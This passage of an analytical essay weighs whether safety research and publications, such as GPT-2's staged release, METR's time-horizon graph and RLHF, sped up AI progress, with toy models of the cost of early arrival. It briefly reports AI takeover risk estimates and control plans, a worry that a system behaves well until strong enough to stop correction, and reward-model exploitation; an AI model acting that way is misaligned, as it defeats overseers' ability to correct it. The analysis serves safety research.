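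Bostrom distinguishes an attention hazard, where the risk comes from drawing attention to an idea that is already known, from an idea hazard, where the idea itself is new. A demonstration can be both. For example, proving that a nuclear bomb is possible reveals a fact and also makes other countries more likely to try to build one.

### GPT-3 and the "organizational push"

The most detailed evidence comes from Ben Cottier's case studies of GPT-3 and similar models for Rethink Priorities. Cottier ranked the factors that made it easier or more likely for other developers to build such models, putting publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first, donated compute second, and free software for training large models third. Both Meta and EleutherAI used that software, so Cottier ranked publicity above something that plainly saved developers work.

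Little of the publicity around GPT-3 came from the paper. According to Toby Shevlane's interviews at OpenAI, the company tried to avoid hype when writing the paper and discussed the model's weaknesses in it. Interest surged later, when people with access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service began posting demonstrations on Twitter. Authors have much less control over what users do with a product than over how they describe it in a paper.

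Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push". The colleagues wanted the models for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, so the push accelerated a project that had begun as safety research.

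These are one analyst's judgements, based partly on interviews and private correspondence, and they are less certain than the ranking makes them look. Cottier was very uncertain whether the hype had much influence on decisions at the leading developers. Irving did not make clear whether the push came from the paper, the excitement afterwards or inside knowledge of GPT-3 before OpenAI announced it. If it came from inside knowledge, DeepMind would have sped up even without a publication from OpenAI. The six months is therefore an estimate of the effect of knowing that GPT-3 existed, and publicity accounts for an unknown part of it.

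The attention a paper draws makes the most difference to developers who have the resources to pursue its idea but aren't yet convinced it is worth pursuing. In 2020 DeepMind and Google were in that position, while EleutherAI was already convinced but didn't have enough chips.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

A decision made for safety can draw attention too. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in February 2019, it released only a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company was worried about people using the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI studied these risks while it released two bigger versions in May and August, and it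 released the full model nine months after the announcement.

Bostrom had warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because secrecy suggests that the idea is valuable. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considered rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Something similar happened with GPT-2 on a small scale. OpenAI's staff monitored online forums and found people discussing how to misuse the model, which they attributed to media attention. These people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI had announced the model and the decision to withhold it at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the media attention the withholding caused.

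Students soon tried to reproduce the full model. Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Munich and later a co-founder of EleutherAI and Conjecture, had a version by June, about four months after the announcement. Leahy had never worked with a Transformer before. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) reports that the project took about 200 hours and €600–800, plus a lot of free computing from a Google programme for researchers. Leahy planned to publish the model in July but decided against it after talking to other researchers. How good the copy was is unclear, because Leahy admits in *Addendum* to letting the training and test data mix.

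The second team released its model while OpenAI was still holding back the largest version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) describes how two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, got results similar to OpenAI's on most datasets using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

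The Brown students set out to copy GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released it, but this doesn't show that the withholding backfired. Had OpenAI published everything in February, anyone could have downloaded the full model months before either copy existed. The attention sped up AI development only if it led somebody to build something better, or build it sooner, than they otherwise would have. NVIDIA trained a GPT-2-style model more than five times as large that August, but it sells chips for AI and had its own reasons to train large models.

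### The dispute over METR's graph

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how long people take to do various software tasks, then found the task length at which each AI system succeeds half the time, which it calls the system's time horizon. On the graph METR published in March 2025, the time horizon doubles about every seven months. This is METR's best-known result, and it doesn't explain how to build AI systems, so any effect it has on the pace of development comes almost entirely through the attention it draws.

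The graph seems more influential than its data justify. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the graph's contrived tasks and small, biased sample of people. *How to game the METR plot* complains that 14 prompts "ruled AI discourse in 2025". A main author of the original paper, writing for METR (2026), agreed that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

In June 2026 the essay *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) argued that the graph probably makes AI more dangerous. Its writer, who had built one of METR's test tasks, worried mainly about investors. *2026*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia, had cited METR's work and called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* also compared the graph with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about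 every two years. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that the law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every chip company invested enough to keep up with the curve.

There is little evidence that this has happened with METR's graph. An investor who cites the graph might have invested just as much without it. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the graph influenced large investments but offers no direct evidence. The trend up to March 2025 also predates the graph's publication. Since then, according to METR, time horizons have grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months. That is twice the rate on the graph, so companies evidently didn't treat the curve as a timetable in the way Moore described. The graph may still have brought them more money to spend.

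One defence of METR's time-horizon graph, from inside METR, is that AI companies were already trying to automate AI research, while the public didn't know that this might be possible within a few years. If the graph had mainly steered investment, companies would be asking METR how to improve their models at long tasks and announcing target time horizons.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, had already made a general case for publishing such measurements, when METR was part of an organisation he ran. He argued that people who work with language models know from experience what the models can do, so measurements mostly inform outsiders. Those who wanted to build AI as fast as possible were already short of compute, money and trained staff, so winning over more enthusiasts would add little, whereas policymakers respond to clear evidence.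 His "wild guess" was that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

Specialists in AI risk mostly agreed. In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy asked 47 senior people in the field whether it should pay for more measurements of this kind. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were in favour or leaned that way, one leaned against, and four had no idea. The funder chose whom to ask, and the lack of anonymity may have discouraged criticism.

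Christiano's argument about insiders is convincing about engineers but less so about investors. Most investors don't build language models, so they too are outsiders who can learn a lot from a simple graph and act on it quickly.

### Would the next result have drawn the same attention?

Attention may be harder to replace than content. Anyone who discovers a method can describe it, but only a few laboratories can get the whole field to take it seriously. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) gives a small example of attention changing while the work stayed the same. The dataset that the students assembled to copy GPT-2 met with some praise in 2019, but went viral only when chatbots became popular four years later.

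Chain-of-thought prompting is a more important example. Christiano writes that people found it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI's staff had discussed it before training the model. If so, the "few years" in Conjecture's account are how long the idea took to spread, rather than how long it took to discover. On this reading, people would have found the idea without Google's paper, but the paper's endorsement of it was harder to replace.

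Christiano instead attributes the delay to few people having access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well. If he is right, an equally famous paper in 2020 might have achieved little, and the technique would have caught on as models improved, whoever wrote about it. Both explanations fit the dates. Google's endorsement would have been hard to replace only if the technique was already useful and people were overlooking it.

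The main argument on the other side is that there is always another impressive result on the way. If OpenAI had not built GPT-3, somebody else's model would eventually have caused a stir, as ChatGPT did in 2022 on a far larger scale. A single result then brings attention forward instead of creating it, and the basic estimate from the first section applies. Suppose that a striking model attracts money that accounts for 5% of the field's progress, and that another model would have attracted the same money eight months later:

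8 months × 5% = 0.4 months

So advanced AI arrives about 12 days earlier. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that attention can have a larger effect than a typical method even when it is replaceable. The estimate may be too low, because some of the money pays for data centres and engineers' training, which remain useful after the eight months.

A paper adds less attention when its field is already famous. In 2019 and 2020, many people with the means to build large language models didn't yet believe in them, so one result could change a lot of minds. The large technology companies are now convinced that AI is important, so another paper adds little to the general excitement. It can still draw people towards a particular approach, as the release of o1 did for reasoning models. A safety researcher at a leading company now has less reason to worry about making AI look promising. The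 larger risk is showing rivals that an approach they overlooked or gave up on does work.

### Attention from regulators and safety researchers

Publicity also reaches people who want to make AI safer. In the months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, it testified in Congress about AI-generated media, and four research organisations began studying the model's misuse, its biases and ways to detect its output. Hugging Face, which makes language software, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington both held back their own large models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that GPT-2's staged release provoked debate but that some experts still recommend the tactic.

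It is harder to say how much good this did. Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, and by 2024 training a model of its class cost about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Jack Clark, who had worked on the release at OpenAI, later compared forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. The lasting benefit, if there was one, was probably that researchers and officials began working on the problem before the models became dangerous.

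Measurements have had a more direct use. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports that several of the benchmarks it went on to fund have been used to test frontier models before release. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* also concedes that governments seem to learn from evidence like METR's graph. But governments usually need new rules, or an agency with suitable powers, before they can act on such evidence, whereas investors need only money. The essay recommends favouring measurements that imply something about how AI development should change, such as tests of how well people can monitor a model's behaviour. Those probably do less to speed up development, because a good score gives investors little reason to expect a more capable model.

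## What is gained or lost if a capability arrives a few months early?

Bringing a capability forward does harm if the world would have used the extra months to prepare for it, and good if people would only have spent them waiting for its benefits. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord examines this trade-off for progress as a whole. He imagines a burst of progress that puts civilisation a year ahead of where it would have been in science, technology, the economy and moral norms, and finds that whether this is good depends on how humanity eventually ends.

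Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that humanity has five years left, and that the quality of life in those years will be 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 on some scale, a total of 60. The burst skips the year worth 10. If an asteroid is going to hit on a fixed date, people get an extra year at the end, when life is at its best:

11 + 12 + 13 + 14 + 15 = 65

Now suppose that humanity ends because somebody invents a weapon that destroys it. The burst brings the invention forward too, so nothing replaces the skipped year:

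11 + 12 + 13 + 14 = 50

The same advance gains 5 in the first case and loses 10 in the second. Ord compares the loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely. The dates of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and the death of the sun don't depend on how fast civilisation develops, while nuclear war or the exhaustion of resources may well come sooner if everything else does. In both cases people give up a year at the present quality of life, and with a fixed end date they get a year at the final quality in return. So

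expected gain = chance of a fixed end date × value of a final year − value of a present year

If final years are ten times as good as present ones, the advance is worthwhile if the chance that the end date is fixed is above 10%.

Unlike Ord's burst, a safety paper with a capability side effect moves only part of civilisation forward. If AI systems become more capable three months early, but the laws and safety methods meant to deal with them arrive no sooner, this changes how likely a catastrophe is as well as when it would happen.

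### A cost per day

Suppose that a further year of preparation would cut the risk of catastrophe by *r* percentage points, and that the benefit builds up evenly over the year. Arriving *D* days early then costs

*r* × *D* / 365 percentage points

| Reduction in risk from a further year, *r* | 3 days early | 30 days early | 12 weeks early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 points | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
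| 5 points | 0.04 | 0.41 | 1.15 |

With *r* = 2, a 20% risk would become 20.46% if dangerous AI arrived twelve weeks early. Nobody has measured *r*, so the values in the table are illustrations. *r* could even be negative, if delay made the AI more dangerous when it eventually arrived.

Even such small changes in risk can matter more than the change of date. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time, and notes that most species in humanity's position could expect about a million more years. If bringing AI forward by three days only brought humanity's end forward by the same amount, humanity would lose three days. If it also raised the chance of extinction by 0.016 percentage points, humanity would lose, on average, about 160 of those million years. Anyone who gives future generations full weight should therefore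 worry mainly about *r*.

### What a further year would buy

*Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three ways delay can help. A protective technology may arrive before the dangerous one, change may come gradually enough for people to adapt, or work that is already reducing the risk may have longer to run. A side effect can help with one of these while hurting another. If a method makes today's models more useful without changing when dangerous ones appear, progress becomes more gradual and no time is lost.

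The value of a year also depends on whether more people could make up for losing it. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a global ban on advanced AI, distinguishes between safety research that can run in parallel and research that has to run in sequence. Many people can observe how current models behave at the same time, for example, but other research has to run in sequence because each step depends on the one before.

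Soares illustrates the difference with a toy model in which learning to control advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years of sequential work, however many people join. If advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would leave the sequential work unfinished when it arrives. Completing all 900 years of parallel work in exchange would not make up for that.

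Soares responds to researchers who say their work advances safety more than capability that such work may add to the safety research that can be done in parallel, which was never the bottleneck, while using up time needed for the research that must be done in sequence.

In the toy model, losing the first year costs nothing and losing the second is fatal. In practice nobody knows where that threshold lies, and the uncertainty smooths out the cost. Suppose that the decisive result is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 25 years, and that having it in time would cut the risk by 50 points. Each further year adds a 4% chance of having it, so

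*r* = 0.04 × 50 = 2 points

Soares's evidence that safety research needs a long sequence of steps comes from the history of mathematics and physics. In several fields, a generation of researchers grew up with slightly wrong concepts, and the next generation had the technical training and fresh perspective to replace those concepts. Some commenters on the essay doubted that AI safety is like this. Engineering often speeds up with enough people and money, as in wartime, and practical techniques that work on current systems might be enough to help build the next safety methods. Soares's examples also all involve human researchers. AI systems that did good conceptual work much faster than people would complete a long sequence of steps in fewer years, though developers would need to trust the results.

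Soares also argues that mainstream research is less likely than unusual research to shorten the time available by much, because someone else would probably have had the same idea within months or a few years. Unusual research will probably not shorten it at all, but could shorten it a lot. A 1% chance of losing two years is an average loss of about seven days, which is worse than a certain loss of three days.

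One commenter on Soares's essay considered the period between people first understanding roughly how to build human-level AI and the arrival of strongly superhuman AI, and guessed that each doubling of its length is worth 0.5–1% of the future. On that guess, shortening the period by three months would lose 0.05–0.09% of the future if it would otherwise last four years, and 0.2–0.4% if it would otherwise last one year. The guess has little support (another commenter expected people to build superhuman AI before they understood how it worked), but it shows why the same delay may be worth more when the period is short.

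### Five scenarios with more and less time

Better-known estimates also suggest that time matters a great deal. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations in which people might try to prevent AI systems from taking control:

- In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in capability.
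- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years.
- In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety.
- In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited compute and little support from its managers.
- In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E. Dividing the 68-point difference by ten years would give an *r* of 6.8 percentage points per year, so a capability that arrived twelve weeks early would raise the risk by about 1.6 percentage points.

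That calculation would be a mistake, because the two plans differ in much more than time. A world that agrees on a ten-year slowdown also has governments that take the danger seriously, companies that accept limits, and a great deal of money and compute for safety work. Even a short lead might achieve a lot in a world with Plan A's determination, while ten extra years in Plan E might achieve little if nobody used them.

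Lead time is also different from the date on which AI arrives. An international agreement that buys ten years still buys ten years if the dangerous systems appear in March rather than June. Early arrival does its damage in Plan A only if it prevents the agreement, or leaves less time to negotiate it. This could still be expensive. If a further year of politics moved 3 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A, it would cut the overall risk by

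0.03 × 68 ≈ 2 points

### When does an early push compound?

Conjecture argues that even a slight acceleration now can bring a catastrophe much closer. AI progress looks exponential for long stretches, so a small gain early on leads to a large one later. People must learn to control lethal systems before the first one arrives, and the gain leaves them less time to do so.

The first part of the argument is right, but an exponential curve doesn't by itself enlarge the shift in the deadline. Suppose that capability starts at 1 on some scale and doubles every year, and that a new method raises it by 10% at the outset. Ten years later it stands at 1,126 instead of 1,024. The gap in capability has grown from 0.1 to 102, but the gap in time is the same as it was at the start:

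shift in date = log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 years, or about 50 days

The curve doesn't have to be exponential for this to hold. If the pace of progress depends only on how far the field has got, an early gain saves the time the field would have needed to make the same gain, and everything afterwards comes earlier by that amount. This remains true if AI systems speed up AI research, because the world without the early gain goes through the same acceleration 50 days later.

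The shift does grow if the early gain permanently speeds up progress. Suppose a striking result attracts investors who would never otherwise have come, and progress is 1% faster from then on. A capability due in ten years arrives 36 days early, and one due in 20 years arrives 72 days early. If the investors would have come a year later anyway, progress is faster for only one year, and the shift stops growing at a little under four days.

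The shift can also shrink if growing compute lets the field make the same progress faster in later years, as in the model of idea production. Conjecture notes that progress along one line of research eventually tapers off as people exhaust it. A field that got an early push along that line may then lose its lead while it waits for the next idea.

Conjecture's better argument is that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher accepts them. A hundred results that each bring AI forward by three days would together bring it forward by 300 days, a loss of 1.6 points at *r* = 2. The sum is that large only if the results are separate contributions. If several of the researchers would have found the same method, adding their individual effects would give the wrong total.

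### Would slowing down only postpone the jump?

Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF research also argued that if nobody makes language models useful, people will underestimate them for longer. Progress will then be slower for a while, but faster and more abrupt once people notice the unused capability, which is called an overhang. Christiano applied the same reasoning to spending. If companies scale up slowly now, they can later scale up quickly from a low base, so he thought it would be safer for the training run that produces transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

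Christiano expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. If they cancel three quarters of it, holding back a method that would bring AI forward by twelve weeks gains only three. At *r* = 2, publishing the method raises the risk by 0.12 points rather than 0.46. Publishing could even reduce the risk, if people learn more from a gradual approach than they would have from the three weeks.

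Conjecture answers that there is no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering a new capability. It cites chain-of-thought prompting, which did little to speed up the field while only a few people knew of it. Developers also build known capabilities into their next models, so removing one overhang gives them a more capable system to start from. No existing theory can be used to determine which capabilities are safe to add to which model. Conjecture argues that each advance carries a risk to humanity, and that this risk grows as AI improves.

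There is little historical evidence that technologies rebound after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. The post looks for a similar jump in other technologies and concludes that there are no examples. The closest case in the online discussion of the post is land speed records, where something like an overhang occurred but didn't last, and few people put much effort into that field. These comparisons are more relevant to a ban than to an unpublished paper, because leaving a paper unpublished holds back an idea but doesn't stop anyone from training larger models.

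Reasoning models are a closer comparison, since rivals matched OpenAI's o1 preview within about four months. The capability had been within reach and arrived quickly, as one would expect of an overhang. If someone had published the method two years earlier, when base models were weaker, the improvement would probably have been more gradual. But companies would have spent those two years refining it, so they might well have had stronger reasoning models by 2024. Christiano's argument supports the first point and Conjecture's supports the second, and we can't tell from this case which effect would have been larger.

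An earlier public awakening to AI also complicates the estimate. Christiano didn't think bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did major harm, and thought it might be a benefit, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was going on in any given week in 2018. For politics, what matters is the time between the awakening and the arrival of dangerous systems. If a product brings the awakening forward by eight months and dangerous AI by one, governments gain seven months in which they know there is a problem, though safety researchers who were already at work still lose a month.

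### Months early on and months near the end

Christiano also expected the great majority of effective safety work to come late, when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems that show the worrying behaviour. If so, *r* is small for a month lost today and much larger for a month lost near the end.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models how the pace of safety research changes once human-level AI (often called AGI) exists. In the model, safety research proceeds at a moderate pace before then, because researchers have to study weaker precursors. Afterward, they can examine the real system and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause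 for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

The harm from a side effect therefore depends heavily on which months it removes. Suppose a year of early preparation cuts the risk by 1 point, while a year's pause to study the finished system cuts it by 10. A method that brings AGI forward by twelve weeks without shortening the later pause raises the risk by 0.23 points. If a method instead lets a rival catch up twelve weeks sooner, and so shortens the pause by twelve weeks, the risk rises by 2.3 points, even if AGI arrives on the same date.

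A leader's pause would be short because present leads amount to months at most. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, much as in Greenblatt's Plan C. The company would keep improving its AI until the systems were capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, then stop and spend most of its lead making sure they could be trusted. It would wait until then mainly because more capable systems can do more safety work per month. Even with this plan, a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome".

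Soares doubts that the world would respond so well near the end, and argues that even a surge of talented researchers then would not be enough, because they would have a handful of years at best. Sequential work that needed 25 years would have to start long before. So even if late work is more productive, early time is worthless only if the essential research can start late and still finish, or if early research on weaker systems is of little use for the dangerous ones.

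### The benefits of arriving sooner

The harms discussed so far don't include what people lose by waiting. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, their risk of dying would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching it at once raises their life expectancy if

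(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. But this compares an immediate launch with no launch ever, and a few months' difference in timing calls for another calculation. In Bostrom's model of timing, 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. If the launch carries a 20% risk, four fifths of those people would have survived it and gone on to live for centuries, so the wait costs 2 points. Waiting also guarantees everyone else a further year of ordinary life, which is worth about 0.07 points. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile only if

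*r* > 2.5 × (1 − 0.2) − 0.07 ≈ 1.9 points

By this standard, the *r* of 2 in the earlier examples barely justifies waiting. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the model's best launch date is about eight months away if the initial risk is 20% and about nine years away if it is 50%.

The 1.9-point threshold is probably too high for a delay of months. Bostrom chose a death rate of 2.5% a year because people would live another 40 years on average if that rate stayed constant. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, since most people are young and will die much later. At that rate, the threshold for a short delay falls to about 0.5 points. A rough count of lives gives a similar result. At *r* = 2, arriving three days early causes about 1.3 million deaths on average, if a catastrophe would kill everyone, and prevents at most 510,000.

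Other assumptions move the threshold in both directions. Bostrom finds that a better quality of life after superintelligence favours an earlier launch, and so does giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. People who value their next ten years more than ten years in a distant century should accept less risk and wait longer.

The calculation counts only people who are alive now. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic worried that people would cite the paper as a general case for acceleration, although it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that the paper covers one component of a fuller moral view, and he did not defend it as the correct view overall.

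Including future generations lowers the threshold enormously. If humanity could last a million years, a year's delay loses about a millionth of the total, so it is worth accepting for any *r* above 0.0001 points. But if people face other threats to humanity's survival while they wait, and safe superintelligence would remove them, *r* also has to exceed the yearly risk from those threats. Natural disasters hardly matter, since Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 points a year. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war could matter much more. If they carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a year spent making AI safer would have to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 points.

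## How much did RLHF contribute to ChatGPT?

RLHF is the most disputed example of a capability side effect, because safety researchers at OpenAI developed it for language models and the company then used it to train ChatGPT. Whether their work sped up AI development depends partly on how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. This is now a historical question, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most of the useful evidence dates from 2017 to 2023, and developers have since changed how they train chatbots.

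### How RLHF works

ChatGPT's forerunner was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made it in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices.
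3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and for each pair its training reduces

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model gives the person's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap in Elo points between two players giving the chance that one beats the other.

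The reward model only approximates human judgement, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those that people compared. A language model that trained on the scores alone could drift towards odd text that happens to score well. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model:

reward = r(answer) − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability under the supervised model)

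If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46. The change is worthwhile only if the answer scores at least 0.46 more than the alternatives.

Even with the penalty, the model picks up the raters' habits. InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions with clear answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

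### From simulated robots to chatbots

Computer scientists were training systems on human ratings well before safety researchers took up the idea. Christiano, Leike and colleagues cite a long line of such work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They acknowledge that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014), and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows Wilson and colleagues (2012).

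"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" extended the approach to deep neural networks and much harder tasks. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and chose the better one. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify with a hand-written reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

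Christiano's stated motive was to make it possible to work on harder alignment problems. Christiano says most machine-learning researchers before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. Christiano was particularly worried that people may be unable to judge the consequences of what an AI system does, and that a system may behave well only until it is strong enough to stop people correcting it. The more ambitious methods Christiano hoped would help, such as having AI assistants help people judge, also had to learn from scarce human judgements, so it made sense to get the simple version working first.

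An attempt to use RLHF on language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues succeeded with a version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model could continue a story in a requested style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. Even with 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences, possibly because some raters checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text.

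This step was partly a multiple discovery. At about the same time, Böhm and colleagues also trained a reward model on human ratings of summaries and used it for reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the drift penalty that Jaques and colleagues had used, and they cite other teams that had used human ratings to train translation and dialogue systems. But Ziegler's team worked with larger models than Böhm's team and on more kinds of task.

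*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) then reported a result with obvious uses for companies. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the advantage in a comparison of two larger models. The team justified the work on safety grounds, arguing that the mistakes of more powerful systems would be harder to spot and more dangerous. Some of its members later applied the method to OpenAI's products, and that effort became InstructGPT.

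### What the InstructGPT experiments measured

InstructGPT's most famous result is that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But that GPT-3 had no fine-tuning at all, so the comparison measures supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together. Other comparisons help to separate them:

| Opponent of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
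|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on the FLAN datasets | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on the T0 datasets | 79% |

The supervised model is the fairest comparison for judging RLHF. On the Elo scale used in chess, the RLHF model's 85% win rate against unprompted GPT-3 is a lead of about 300 points, and its 73% win rate against the supervised model is a lead of about 175. By this measure, the supervised stage contributed about 125 of the 300 points and RLHF contributed the rest. The split is rough because preferences between pairs of models don't always fit a single scale. In this table, prompted GPT-3 does slightly better than the supervised model, but in other tests by Ouyang and colleagues it does worse.

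RLHF mainly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. RLHF also initially lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some pre-training text into the reinforcement-learning stage.

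These experiments are limited evidence about ChatGPT. Contractors rated answers to prompts from OpenAI's early customers, and only 8.4% of those prompts were chat. The rest were mostly requests to write something, answer a question or suggest ideas. No published experiment compares ChatGPT with an otherwise identical version without RLHF.

### Following instructions without RLHF

Other laboratories were already teaching language models to follow instructions without using human preferences. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote examples from 62 public datasets as instructions, such as a request to say whether a film review is positive. They fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters on these instructions to produce FLAN. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they left out every dataset of one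 type, trained on the rest and tested on the missing type. Given only an instruction, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) presented T0, a model built by a large collaboration that included Hugging Face. Volunteers at 24 institutions had written more than 2,000 prompt templates for public datasets. T0 has only 11 billion parameters, but it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets for types of task it had not trained on.

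The two teams worked independently, and both published before OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, so training models on instructions was highly replaceable by 2021. The benefit also depended on model size, at least at Google, where the same training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new types of task.

OpenAI found that training on public datasets served its customers poorly. When it trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of these datasets, both versions did slightly worse than its own supervised model. The test used prompts from OpenAI's customers, which favoured the models it had trained on similar prompts. Public datasets mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and factual questions. Those two made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Reinforcement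 learning can't explain why the supervised model did better, because that model was trained without it. OpenAI had better examples because it had customers and could pay people to write the answers they wanted.

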